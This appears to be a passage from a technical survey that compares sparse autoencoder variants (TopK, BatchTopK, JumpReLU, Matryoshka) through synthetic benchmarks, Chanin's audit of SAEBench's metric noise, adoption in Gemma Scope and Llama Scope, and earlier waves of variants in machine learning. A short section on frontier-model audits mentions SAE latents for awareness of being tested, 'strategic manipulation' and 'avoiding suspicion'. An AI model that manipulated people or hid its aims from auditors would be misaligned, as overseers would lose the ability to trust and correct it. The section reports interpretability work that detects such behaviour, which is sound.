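Researchers can check directly whether an SAE finds the right features by training it on artificial activations made from features they chose. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each activation from about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the right number of latents and the right L0, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

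| | All features equally common | Some features far rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none recovered | 7–9% recovered |

In the first test, BatchTopK explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 features. In the second, all four variants explained about 71 per cent, but TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. The reconstruction scores alone would not have shown this difference. Almost all the features recovered were among the most common.

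Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) also found an advantage for TopK on artificial data when it used trained SAE dictionaries to initialize a slower dictionary-learning method. From a TopK dictionary, that method started at 0.87 for matching the true features and reached 0.94 within 5 rounds, while from a random dictionary it started at 0.30 and needed about 50 rounds. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries gave a smaller head start.

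TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations. On Gemma-2-2B, the frozen versions of TopK were about as competitive with the trained version as those of BatchTopK and JumpReLU were with theirs, and Korznikov and colleagues concluded that TopK's success was an artefact of the simplified data. The features in that data occur independently and are unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, each feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of roughly 0.36.

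*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test meant to resemble a language model more closely. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and a feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15. Two-thirds of the features are arranged in hierarchies, where a specific feature can appear only when its more general parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". Some features are much more common than others, many tend to occur together, and about 34 are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

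The benchmark scores both halves of an SAE. For the decoder, it pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosine similarities. For the encoder, it checks whether each latent fires when its feature is present, using

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the latent's firings that are correct and $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances that it catches. The second score matters because a latent can have the right direction and still be useless as a detector. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains how this happens in TopK SAEs: the decoder learns a correct direction, but other latents nearly always beat that latent to a place in the top $k$, so it almost never fires.

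Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at several sparsities, with five seeds each. Matryoshka did best on both scores, with an $F_1$ of up to about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly equal. The differences between seeds were mostly too small to see on the plots, so chance doesn't explain this ranking. Linear probes trained on the same activations averaged 0.974. This reproduces the advantage of probes over SAEs in a setting where every concept really is a direction.

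The fifth design, Matching Pursuit, picks its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction but recovered features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved further while its feature recovery got worse, because it reduced the error by using accidental overlaps between features. A better sparsity-fidelity curve can therefore come from fitting these overlaps rather than learning the true features.

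Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK. Korznikov and colleagues did, when they ran their own four SAEs on the same benchmark, and their ranking was almost the reverse. The table gives the average similarity between true features and the closest latents:

| Variant | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

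The two teams probably used different dictionary sizes. If the average covers all 16,384 features, a dictionary of 4,096 latents could not reach 0.825, because each latent would have to lie close to several nearly perpendicular features at once. Training also differed, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted JumpReLU's settings for artificial data and gave Matryoshka an improved method for reviving dead latents, while Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their earlier test.

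Synthetic tests therefore don't yet give a general ranking of the variants. Matryoshka's win in *SynthSAEBench* is good evidence that it helps when features form hierarchies and the dictionary is too small, the situation it was designed for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the hierarchy's depth but didn't report results without a hierarchy. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they distribute active latents across inputs, so TopK's large lead may come partly from training and needs an independent repeat with careful tuning.

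### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin's May 2026 audit examined six of the evaluations in SAEBench, which Chanin co-authored. The simplest check ran each evaluation five times on the same SAE, changing only the seed. Any variation in the score then comes from the evaluation, for example from the choice of latents or the training of a probe.

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of those five scores. If someone evaluates two equally good SAEs once each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about $s\sqrt{2}$, because both scores contain noise. For 95 per cent confidence with only five repeats, the multiplier is 2.776, so the smallest reliable difference is

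$$2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For SCR with ten latents, $s$ is 0.008, which gives about 0.031. If one SAE scores 0.17 and another 0.19, a single run of each is not enough to rank them.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL (disentanglement score) | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
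| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SAEBench's original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

(Chanin calculated the last column from unrounded standard deviations.) For TPP with 50 latents, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score. The most precise metric uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, which SAEBench added after publication. It is precise at least partly because it averages over so many datasets, while the original probing metric uses five.

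Averaging several runs reduces the threshold. With three runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula gives $2.27s$, and with five it gives $1.46s$. (The paper prints 1.6 and 1.0, which leave out the factor of $\sqrt{2}$.)

These thresholds cover only the noise from evaluating a finished SAE. A claim about a variant also has to allow for noise from training, which can be larger. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the one-latent probing score of trained BatchTopK SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.026 over three seeds, about three times the evaluation noise in Chanin's table. The frozen-decoder SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.014, which gives a pooled value of 0.021. With three seeds each, the smallest reliable difference is therefore about 0.05. The trained SAEs scored 0.029 higher, so the experiment was too small to show whether their lead was real. This is another reason not to treat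 the two as equal.

Some variants improve scores by far more than the noise. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) introduced an encoder that scores each latent by the angle between its weights and the activation, ignoring the activation's length. On the language model Qwen3-8B, one-latent probing accuracy rose from 0.667 to 0.808, averaged over three training seeds, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.006. The gain is about 13 times the smallest reliable difference here, which is about 0.011, so chance isn't a plausible explanation. Reconstruction was tied and interpretability was about the same, so the usual sparsity-fidelity comparison would not have shown the gain. The result still comes from the inventors' own experiment.

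### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin also tested whether scores improve while an SAE trains. The first experiment used four SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, trained on 1.5 billion tokens and saved at 28 points. Reconstruction, probing and automated interpretability improved throughout training for all four. TPP and SCR scores fell for all four when the tests removed 50 or more latents. At SCR's standard setting of ten latents, scores still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

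Chanin treats the falling scores as a clear sign of a bad metric, since they imply that an SAE gets worse the longer it trains. But training rewards absorption, so a BatchTopK SAE might really become worse at isolating general concepts as its reconstruction improves, in which case the drop in SCR would be accurate. The falling scores are consistent with both explanations, so tests on SAEs of known quality are also needed.

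### Different seeds, different winners

The harder experiment compared four versions of Matryoshka that differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes they sampled at each training step. Chanin trained each version with three seeds, saved it repeatedly during training, and split the variation in each score into differences between versions, differences between seeds of the same version, and changes during a run.

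| Metric | Between versions | Between seeds | During a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, ten latents | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| SAEBench's original probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, fewer than one trial in a thousand had differences between versions accounting for more than 20 per cent of the variation. Only 7 of the 34 scores exceeded that threshold. Four are basic statistics about reconstruction and live latents, and three of these measure nearly the same thing. The other three are the probing scores on the 113 datasets with one latent and with five, and RAVEL's disentanglement score.

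On nine of the 34 scores, a different version came out best with each of the three seeds. On SCR at ten latents, for instance, a researcher who trained each version once would have reported one of three winners, depending on the seed. If all four versions were equally good, three seeds would give three different winners in $\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{4}$, or about 38 per cent, of cases, which is about 13 of the 34 scores. Chanin found only nine, so the count illustrates the problem but adds no evidence for it. On another nine scores, the same version came out best with every seed, compared with about two expected by chance, so some metrics do contain real information about the versions.

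The four versions may also be almost equally good. Nobody knows their true quality, so a metric that finds no difference between them might be working correctly. But the experiment does show that a small lead for one version, measured on one seed, isn't evidence for that version. The metrics' rankings of these four similar SAEs also barely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs in the earlier experiment.

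Most of the computing time in repeat runs goes to evaluation. Chanin estimates that training the 16 SAEs in these two experiments took about 84 hours on a high-end GPU, while evaluating all the saved copies took 500 to 650 hours.

### Checking the metrics on SAEs of known quality

For the last part of the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on *SynthSAEBench*, using its five designs at seven sparsities, and created artificial versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tests. A good metric should rank the SAEs roughly by how well they recover the true features. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric and the decoder's similarity to the true features, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relationship and −1 the reverse order.

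| Metric | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for one feature (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAE to learn (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing did well, though it is better at identifying poor SAEs than at ranking good ones. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, even though their true similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

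TPP had no relationship with quality at its standard setting of ten latents. With more latents it did correlate with quality, but the correlation was even stronger on features that the SAEs were not expected to have learned, so TPP is probably measuring something other than clean recovery. Its correlation with the encoder's $F_1$ was negative at all three settings.

SCR looks acceptable with ten latents and becomes misleading with more. Even with ten, a perfect SAE built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect SAE has a single latent for an unwanted feature, so setting ten latents to zero also removes useful information. That would lower the best SAEs' scores more as the number of zeroed latents grows, which fits the negative correlations. In three altered versions of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with quality ranged from −0.10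 to 0.90, though each figure comes from only five SAEs.

Automated interpretability needs real text and RAVEL needs a real language model, so Chanin could not check either in this way. The audit also left out the absorption and unlearning metrics. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs.

### The best of seven

Comparing many variants creates another source of error even when the metric is sound. Suppose seven variants are equally good and their scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise. One of them will still come first. Its expected lead over the true average, in standard deviations, is

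$$7\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^6\,dx \approx 1.35$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. The formula adds up the possible winning scores, each weighted by the chance that one variant gets that score and the other six fall below it.

With SCR's evaluation noise of 0.008, the winner would look about 0.011 better than it is. With the training noise of 0.026 that Korznikov and colleagues found for one-latent probing, it would look 0.035 better. The same inflation occurs when a researcher tries seven settings of a new method and compares the best result with a single baseline run.

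By symmetry, the worst of the seven looks 1.35 standard deviations too bad, so the expected gap between best and worst is 2.7. The usual threshold for a reliable difference applies only to two variants chosen before anyone saw the scores. When the noise level is known exactly, that threshold is 2.77 standard deviations, but it rises to 4.17 for the best and worst of seven.

This kind of luck is a less likely explanation when the same variant wins repeatedly. If seven equally good variants were compared at three sparsities with independent noise, one of them would win all three only about once in 49 times. Matryoshka's lead in SAEBench extends over a range of sparsities, so a biased metric is more of a concern than chance, because it would favour the same variant every time.

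### Which parts of Matryoshka's lead survive

Matryoshka led on five SAEBench metrics at the usual sparsities. The new evidence removes most of the support for two of those leads, on SCR and TPP, and for the finding that larger dictionaries lower the SCR scores of most variants but generally raise Matryoshka's. Matryoshka may still be better at isolating concepts, but these two metrics are not good evidence for it.

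Matryoshka's lead on probing is uncertain. Probing tracks true quality reasonably well, but the original version of the metric can tell two variants apart from single runs only if their scores differ by at least about 0.035, and SAEBench's scores for the variants fell within a narrow range. *SynthSAEBench* supports Matryoshka's lead, but the tests by Korznikov and colleagues count against it.

Repeated RAVEL evaluations of the same SAE barely differ, but the scores of BatchTopK SAEs trained with three different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.049 in the frozen-control experiment. If two SAEs were each trained only once, a small difference between their scores could easily disappear on retraining. The soft-frozen control's score shows that an SAE can do well on RAVEL without latents that closely match the model's features.

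The absorption result holds up best. Matryoshka's absorption rate was about a tenth of BatchTopK's, and the nested loss gives a clear reason to expect a lower rate. Nobody has yet published the same comparison over several training seeds, but the gap is far larger than the noise in any metric that Chanin audited.

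## What was adopted and built upon

One sign that a variant is a refinement is that later work relies on it. If people who didn't invent a method use it, it must at least work with their models, data and budget. But adoption is weak evidence that a variant learns better latents, because most researchers pick one without training the alternatives. They may be copying a well-known laboratory or using their software's default.

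### Three large collections

Google DeepMind introduced JumpReLU in July 2024 and a month later released a collection of JumpReLU SAEs covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) explains that JumpReLU had slightly better fidelity at a given sparsity and, unlike TopK, lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. The team trained more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the different sparsity levels, using more than a fifth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The team trusted JumpReLU enough to use it at this scale, but it had also invented the method, so this is not an independent endorsement. It had already dropped Gated SAEs, which it had introduced only four months before the release.

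*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) combined TopK and JumpReLU, neither of which was invented by the group behind it, led from Fudan University in China. The group trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with TopK, because it let them choose L0 in advance and then watch the reconstruction error fall. After training, they replaced the TopK rule with a JumpReLU threshold that leaves $k$ latents active on average, so that a latent no longer stays off just because others are stronger. The resulting SAEs have the same form as a trained BatchTopK SAE, and *Llama Scope* appeared two months before the BatchTopK paper.

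Google DeepMind released its second collection, for the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept JumpReLU but added several later ideas. Its main penalty, which pushes L0 towards a chosen target, is the one the JumpReLU paper had suggested, apart from a scale factor. It adapted a second penalty, on latents that fire very often, from the 2025 blog post by Smith and colleagues. An aggressive version of this penalty eliminated all latents that fire on more than a tenth of tokens. *Gemma Scope 2* also used Matryoshka training, which Google DeepMind (2025) promoted as a way to detect more useful concepts.

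The clearest case of small variants adding up is a set of SAEs that combines changes from at least three earlier projects. Matryoshka also helped with the new problem of training crosscoders, which are SAEs that read several layers at once. Training them from scratch takes a lot of compute, so McDougall and colleagues started from finished single-layer SAEs and took latents from the front of each dictionary, where Matryoshka puts the general ones. At first this gave them many copies of the same concept from different layers, so they began skipping latents that resembled one they had already taken.

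The same team was "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures", having deprioritised such work earlier in the year.

### BatchTopK in smaller studies

Several smaller studies used BatchTopK for training, although none of the three collections did. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for kinds of text on which one language model outperforms another, used it because it sets the average L0 directly. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) applied it to a model that designs molecules, and noted that there was no L1 coefficient to tune. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, whose latents can carry information from one token to the next, every SAE in the main comparison uses BatchTopK with $k = 20$.

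The software points researchers the same way. Karvonen recommends BatchTopK as a good default in dictionary_learning, a code library for training SAEs. In SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to another training library, the maintainers label each variant as either state of the art or "legacy":

| Variant | Introduced | Collections trained with it | SAELens label |
|---|---|---|---|
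| ReLU with L1 | 2023 | None of the three | Legacy |
| Gated | April 2024 | None of the three | Legacy |
| TopK | June 2024 | Llama Scope | Legacy |
| JumpReLU | July 2024 | Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 | State of the art |
| BatchTopK | July 2024 (forum post) | None of the three | State of the art |
| Matryoshka | December 2024 | Gemma Scope 2, with JumpReLU | State of the art |

The Llama Scope group has apparently moved on from plain TopK too. Its current guide, OpenMOSS's *Train SAEs*, describes JumpReLU and BatchTopK as the usual modern choices.

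The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists Gated SAEs among the variants to consider for attention outputs and for early, middle and late layers of the residual stream. But the open collections it names for models above a billion parameters all use TopK or JumpReLU. Gated SAEs now seem to appear mainly in recommendations and as a baseline.

### What a fixed L0 saves

Gao and colleagues had already listed simpler comparisons and faster iteration among the advantages of setting L0 directly. How much compute this saves depends on what the researcher needs. To get a single SAE with an L0 of about 50 on a new model, a researcher using a penalty coefficient might train five SAEs at different settings and keep the closest. With BatchTopK, they would set $k = 50$ and train one, which takes 80 per cent less compute if all the runs are equally long.

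The saving is smaller if the runs can share the work of producing activations. Let $A$ be the cost of running the language model to collect and store activations, and $T$ the cost of training one SAE on them. The five-run sweep costs $A + 5T$ and the single run costs $A + T$, so the share saved is

$$\frac{4T}{A + 5T}$$

If collecting the activations costs four times as much as training one SAE, the saving falls to 44 per cent.

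The saving in money is trivial for small SAEs. At Karvonen's price of about $1.20 for six, four extra runs would cost around 80 cents, and the researcher's time probably matters more. For large SAEs, the saving is substantial. One training step for a Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPU chips. At 4,096 tokens per step, training on 8 billion tokens takes almost two million steps, or about 24 hours. Four extra runs would take the same eight chips about four more days.

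BatchTopK saves much less for a researcher who wants SAEs at several sparsities. Lieberum and colleagues released about five sparsity levels for each site, and Karvonen and colleagues trained six for each variant and dictionary size in *SAEBench*. Both groups would have needed several runs with BatchTopK as well. BatchTopK also saves little compared with JumpReLU trained towards a target L0, as in Gemma Scope 2.

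The choice between variants doesn't seem to have depended on which had fewer dead latents. Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents, but He and colleagues rarely had any and dropped the loss. The remedies for dead latents also spread independently of TopK and are still used in SAEs that no longer use it. All three collections initialize each SAE's encoder as the transpose of its decoder, as Gao and colleagues did, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* combines their auxiliary loss with BatchTopK.

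### How much convenient code explains

The history of JumpReLU suggests that convenience has a large effect on which methods researchers adopt. In January 2025, Anthropic published a better way to train JumpReLU SAEs, but without code or benchmarks. According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, a forum post from the team behind *Sparse but Wrong*, other researchers mostly ignored it. The main libraries already had Google DeepMind's version, and most people preferred BatchTopK because it was much easier to train. According to the post, L0 hardly fell during the first billion tokens with DeepMind's version, so training looked broken.

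Anthropic's version replaces the count of active latents with a smoother penalty. For a latent of strength $z$ whose direction has length one, the penalty is proportional to

$$\tanh(cz)$$

With $c = 4$, the default in SAELens, this term is 0.38 for a strength of 0.1, 0.999 for a strength of 1 and almost exactly 1 for a strength of 2. Strong latents are therefore penalized about equally, as they would be if the penalty counted active latents, and the penalty hardly shrinks them. But for weak latents the penalty has a slope that gradient descent can follow, which may be why L0 responds sooner. In the forum post's experiments, these SAEs beat BatchTopK at sparse probing when L0 was high. Most researchers couldn't easily try the method until someone added it to SAELens.

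The post describes one team's experience and gives no count of users. Not every team had the original difficulty, since Karvonen and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs for *SAEBench* on only 500 million tokens. Still, a slow start would help explain why choices differed between the large collections and the smaller studies. Google DeepMind trained each Gemma Scope SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, so losing the first billion mattered little. The SAEs in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* were trained on about half a billion in total.

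BatchTopK's popularity is good evidence that it is easy to use, which counts as a gain in resource use, but poor evidence that it learns better latents. A shared default can be useful even if the choice was partly arbitrary. For example, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses the same selection rule, dictionary size and $k$ for four SAE designs, so differences in their results are less likely to come from how they enforce sparsity.

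### Transcoders and turn-averaged SAEs

Several newer tools have a different purpose from the SAE but reuse its activation functions. A *transcoder* reads the input $x$ of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output $y$:

$$z = \sigma(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{y} = W_D z + b_D, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|y - \hat{y}\|_2^2$$

A transcoder describes what the layer computes, while an SAE describes a single activation. The activation function $\sigma$ can be JumpReLU, TopK or BatchTopK. In the Llama Scope group's library, the same configuration defines an SAE if the input and output locations are identical and a transcoder if they differ.

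In a *cross-layer transcoder*, a latent can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Barez and colleagues describe the version that Anthropic uses to trace how latents influence each other as a model produces an answer. This version builds on earlier progress on activation functions by combining JumpReLU with the tanh penalty, but its reconstructions are still unreliable. When researchers used them to replace all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

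In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, published in June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson averaged the activations over a whole turn of a conversation and trained a BatchTopK SAE on the averages. They didn't have to change the SAE design or the training code. An ordinary SAE gives a separate list of active latents for every token, so a 300-token answer with an L0 of 128 produces 38,400 values to look through. The *turn-averaged SAE* gives about 128 active latents for the entire answer. Training on 1.58 million turns took about an hour and a half on four GPUs.

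In one example, a model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged SAE had active latents for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the ordinary SAE's latents covered only digits and numerical reasoning. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that the turn-averaged latents described a turn more completely 77 per cent of the time. Ordinary latents were better for picking out a particular turn from ten, with 95 per cent accuracy against 74, because they often reveal specific words.

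Der and colleagues also trained a single SAE for both purposes by adapting the Matryoshka loss. The loss trains half of the latents to reconstruct the average and the full set to reconstruct each token. The table gives the squared error as a share of the activation's average squared length, so an SAE that output only zeros would score 1.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
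| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Combined | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The combined SAE is nearly as accurate as each specialised one, so the Matryoshka idea proved useful for more than reducing absorption. Using BatchTopK mattered less, because averaging works with any SAE design.

### Audits of frontier models

Anthropic also uses SAEs to examine its own models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report from February 2026, lists SAE latents among the interpretability methods Anthropic tried as "practical tools" in its alignment assessment. Its researchers typically start from a transcript with worrying behaviour and look for latents that seem important, such as ones for distress or awareness of being tested. They can then use those latents as probes on other transcripts. Even a short transcript can activate thousands of latents, so for Opus 4.6 they compared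 contrasting prompts to narrow them down.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's latents included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers used gradients to find which latents affected the model's behaviour.

These audits show that a leading developer thinks SAEs are worth running, but they don't measure how much the SAEs helped. In *AuditBench*, SAEs gave an AI investigator little benefit. The audits also don't show that any one variant is better. SAELens's maintainers name Anthropic as a user of JumpReLU, but Anthropic's own tests in 2024 found the newer designs about equally interpretable.

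### Collections, code and people

The open collections save other groups from training their own SAEs, which was one of Llama Scope's stated aims. They also make it easier to test SAEs critically, so some of the best evidence against SAEs depends on work by people who were trying to improve them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed limits on the errors of SAEs from Llama Scope and the Gemma collections. Chanin's audit used a Gemma Scope SAE, and Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs using SAEs from *SAEBench*.

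A collection can also make one variant look more popular than it is. Anyone who studies Gemma 2 with ready-made SAEs will probably use JumpReLU because Lieberum and colleagues chose it. Counting the papers that use each variant would count that one decision many times.

Shared code has spread across laboratories and variants. McDougall and colleagues trained their multi-layer JumpReLU models with code adapted from Leo Gao's, which OpenAI had built for TopK to exploit the small number of active latents. The dictionary_learning library includes eight tested SAE designs, and adding another takes a single file of about 350 lines. This makes it easy to run proper baselines and also to produce yet another variant.

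Researchers also received training through this wave of work, many of them at MATS, where fellows spend 12 weeks with a mentor and can sometimes stay another 6 to 12 months. Bussmann and colleagues developed BatchTopK there. Three members of the *SAEBench* team, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and David Chanin, were MATS fellows. Chanin later audited the benchmark, and Callum McDougall, another team member, went on to lead Gemma Scope 2.

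It is hard to know how much the variants contributed to this, because the same people might have learned as much from another interpretability project. Small SAE variants do suit a short fellowship, since they take little compute to train and a fellow can compare one with existing methods in a few weeks. But a fellow who learns mainly to improve the sparsity-fidelity curve is practising on a measure that often fails to predict how well an SAE does at practical tasks.

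## Earlier waves of variants in machine learning, and the value of parallel work

Machine learning had waves of small variants long before SAEs. In several, researchers later re-tested many variants under equal conditions and found much smaller gains than the original papers reported. But a few variants held up, and some are now standard in large language models.

### GANs and the effect of tuning

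A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. Many variants keep this set-up and change the loss. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared five of them with two versions of the original. For each method on each of four image datasets, they tried 100 random combinations of settings, then retrained the best one 50 times with different seeds. Repeating the study would take almost seven years on a single GPU.

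The table shows two well-known variants and the better version of the original. The scores measure how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Original GAN | WGAN | WGAN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.8 | 6.7 | 20.3 |
| Clothing | 26.5 | 21.5 | 24.5 |
| Small photographs | 58.5 | 55.2 | 55.8 |
| Faces | 55.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 |

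Lucic and colleagues concluded that most methods could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that no variant consistently beat the original. Their results look better for WGAN than this suggests. It tied with the original on digits and beat it on the other three datasets by more than the variation between seeds, although the 50 repeat runs don't measure how much this depended on which settings the search happened to try. WGAN-GP was far ahead on faces and far behind on digits, so a team that tested it on only one dataset could have reported a large improvement or a failure, depending on which dataset it chose.

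*StudioGAN* (2022) introduced a library that let researchers compare 30 GANs. Diffusion models, which work differently, then replaced GANs for most image generation, so even the GAN variants that worked had only a few years to be useful.

### Metric learning and weak baselines

Metric learning trains a network to place images of the same kind of thing close together, which is useful for tasks such as finding similar products. Many papers reported relative improvements of more than 100 per cent over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) re-tested 14 methods published between 2006 and 2019. They tuned each one with 50 rounds of automated search, kept the test data out of the tuning, and averaged ten runs with the best settings. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the closest match was correct.

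| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of 12 later methods |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Online products | 73.1 | 76.2 |

Much of the apparent progress came from poor baselines. Many papers copied low scores for the contrastive loss, some of which apparently came from a 2016 paper that trained on only a fraction of the available image pairs (for example, 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images). Another widely cited paper used a stronger pretrained network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7 per cent on birds, compared with 41.1 per cent for the usual one.

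One of the re-tested losses, N-pairs, did slightly worse than the contrastive loss on the bird and car datasets and slightly better on the product dataset. A re-test can only show that a variant is redundant for the tasks it covers. N-pairs looks redundant on these datasets, but researchers were also using the same loss, under the names InfoNCE and NT-Xent, to train networks on unlabelled data.

Research on recommender systems had the same problem with baselines. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) examined neural methods published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They could reproduce 12, and simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, could outperform 11 of those. Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar when they compared SAE probes with ordinary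 linear probes.

### Which changes to the Transformer lasted

The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, dates from 2017. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 changes to it on a model with 223 million parameters. They kept the training settings fixed, measured performance on several language tasks, and found that most changes didn't help.

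Fixed settings may have put some variants at a disadvantage, so the team tried 25 configurations of one that had done badly. Its training loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265 but stayed above the untuned baseline's 2.182. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

Most of the changes that helped were minor, added parameters or computation, or were first developed in the same codebase. The last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the inventors' code. The minor changes included SwiGLU, which replaces the activation function with a product of two terms, and RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling activations. SwiGLU raised the score on a set of language-understanding tasks from 71.7 to 76.0 with about the same amount of computation. RMSNorm raised it from the same baseline to 75.5 and made training about 5 per cent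 faster.

Both are now standard in open models such as Llama and Mistral, according to *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). SwiGLU is an especially good counterexample to the idea that small variants are a waste, because it changes the same part of the network as most 2024 SAE variants.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on 12 tests and trained the baseline with three seeds to see how much its accuracy varied. Six changes appeared to help. But with 19 comparisons, there is a 62 per cent chance of at least one false positive even if none of the changes has any effect. After a strict correction, only two gains remained significant, and one of those methods failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

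The title's conclusion may be too pessimistic. All seven promising changes that finished training at the larger size beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. The biggest gain came from a combination that had been indistinguishable from the baseline at the smaller size. If scores vary as little at 3 billion parameters as at 1.2 billion, even the smallest lead is more than four standard deviations. However, all seven changes were compared with the same single baseline run, so an unusually low score on that run could have made every change look good.

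### Many small gains or a few large ones

Small changes can add up even if most of them fail. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with published recipes and datasets from different years. The 2025 recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than the 2019 recipe to reach the same score on simple tests. Its improvements, many of them small, included better optimisers, position encodings, normalisation and activation functions. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.

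Together, the newer recipe and data improved efficiency by about 1.57 times a year, or 15 times over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 3.7 and 12 times would give 44. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar shortfall from combining several changes in small models. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold. Multiplying the gains claimed in a series of papers can therefore overstate progress even when each claim is true.

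Gundlach and colleagues also estimated where the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from, for models trained with 2023 budgets:

| Change | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
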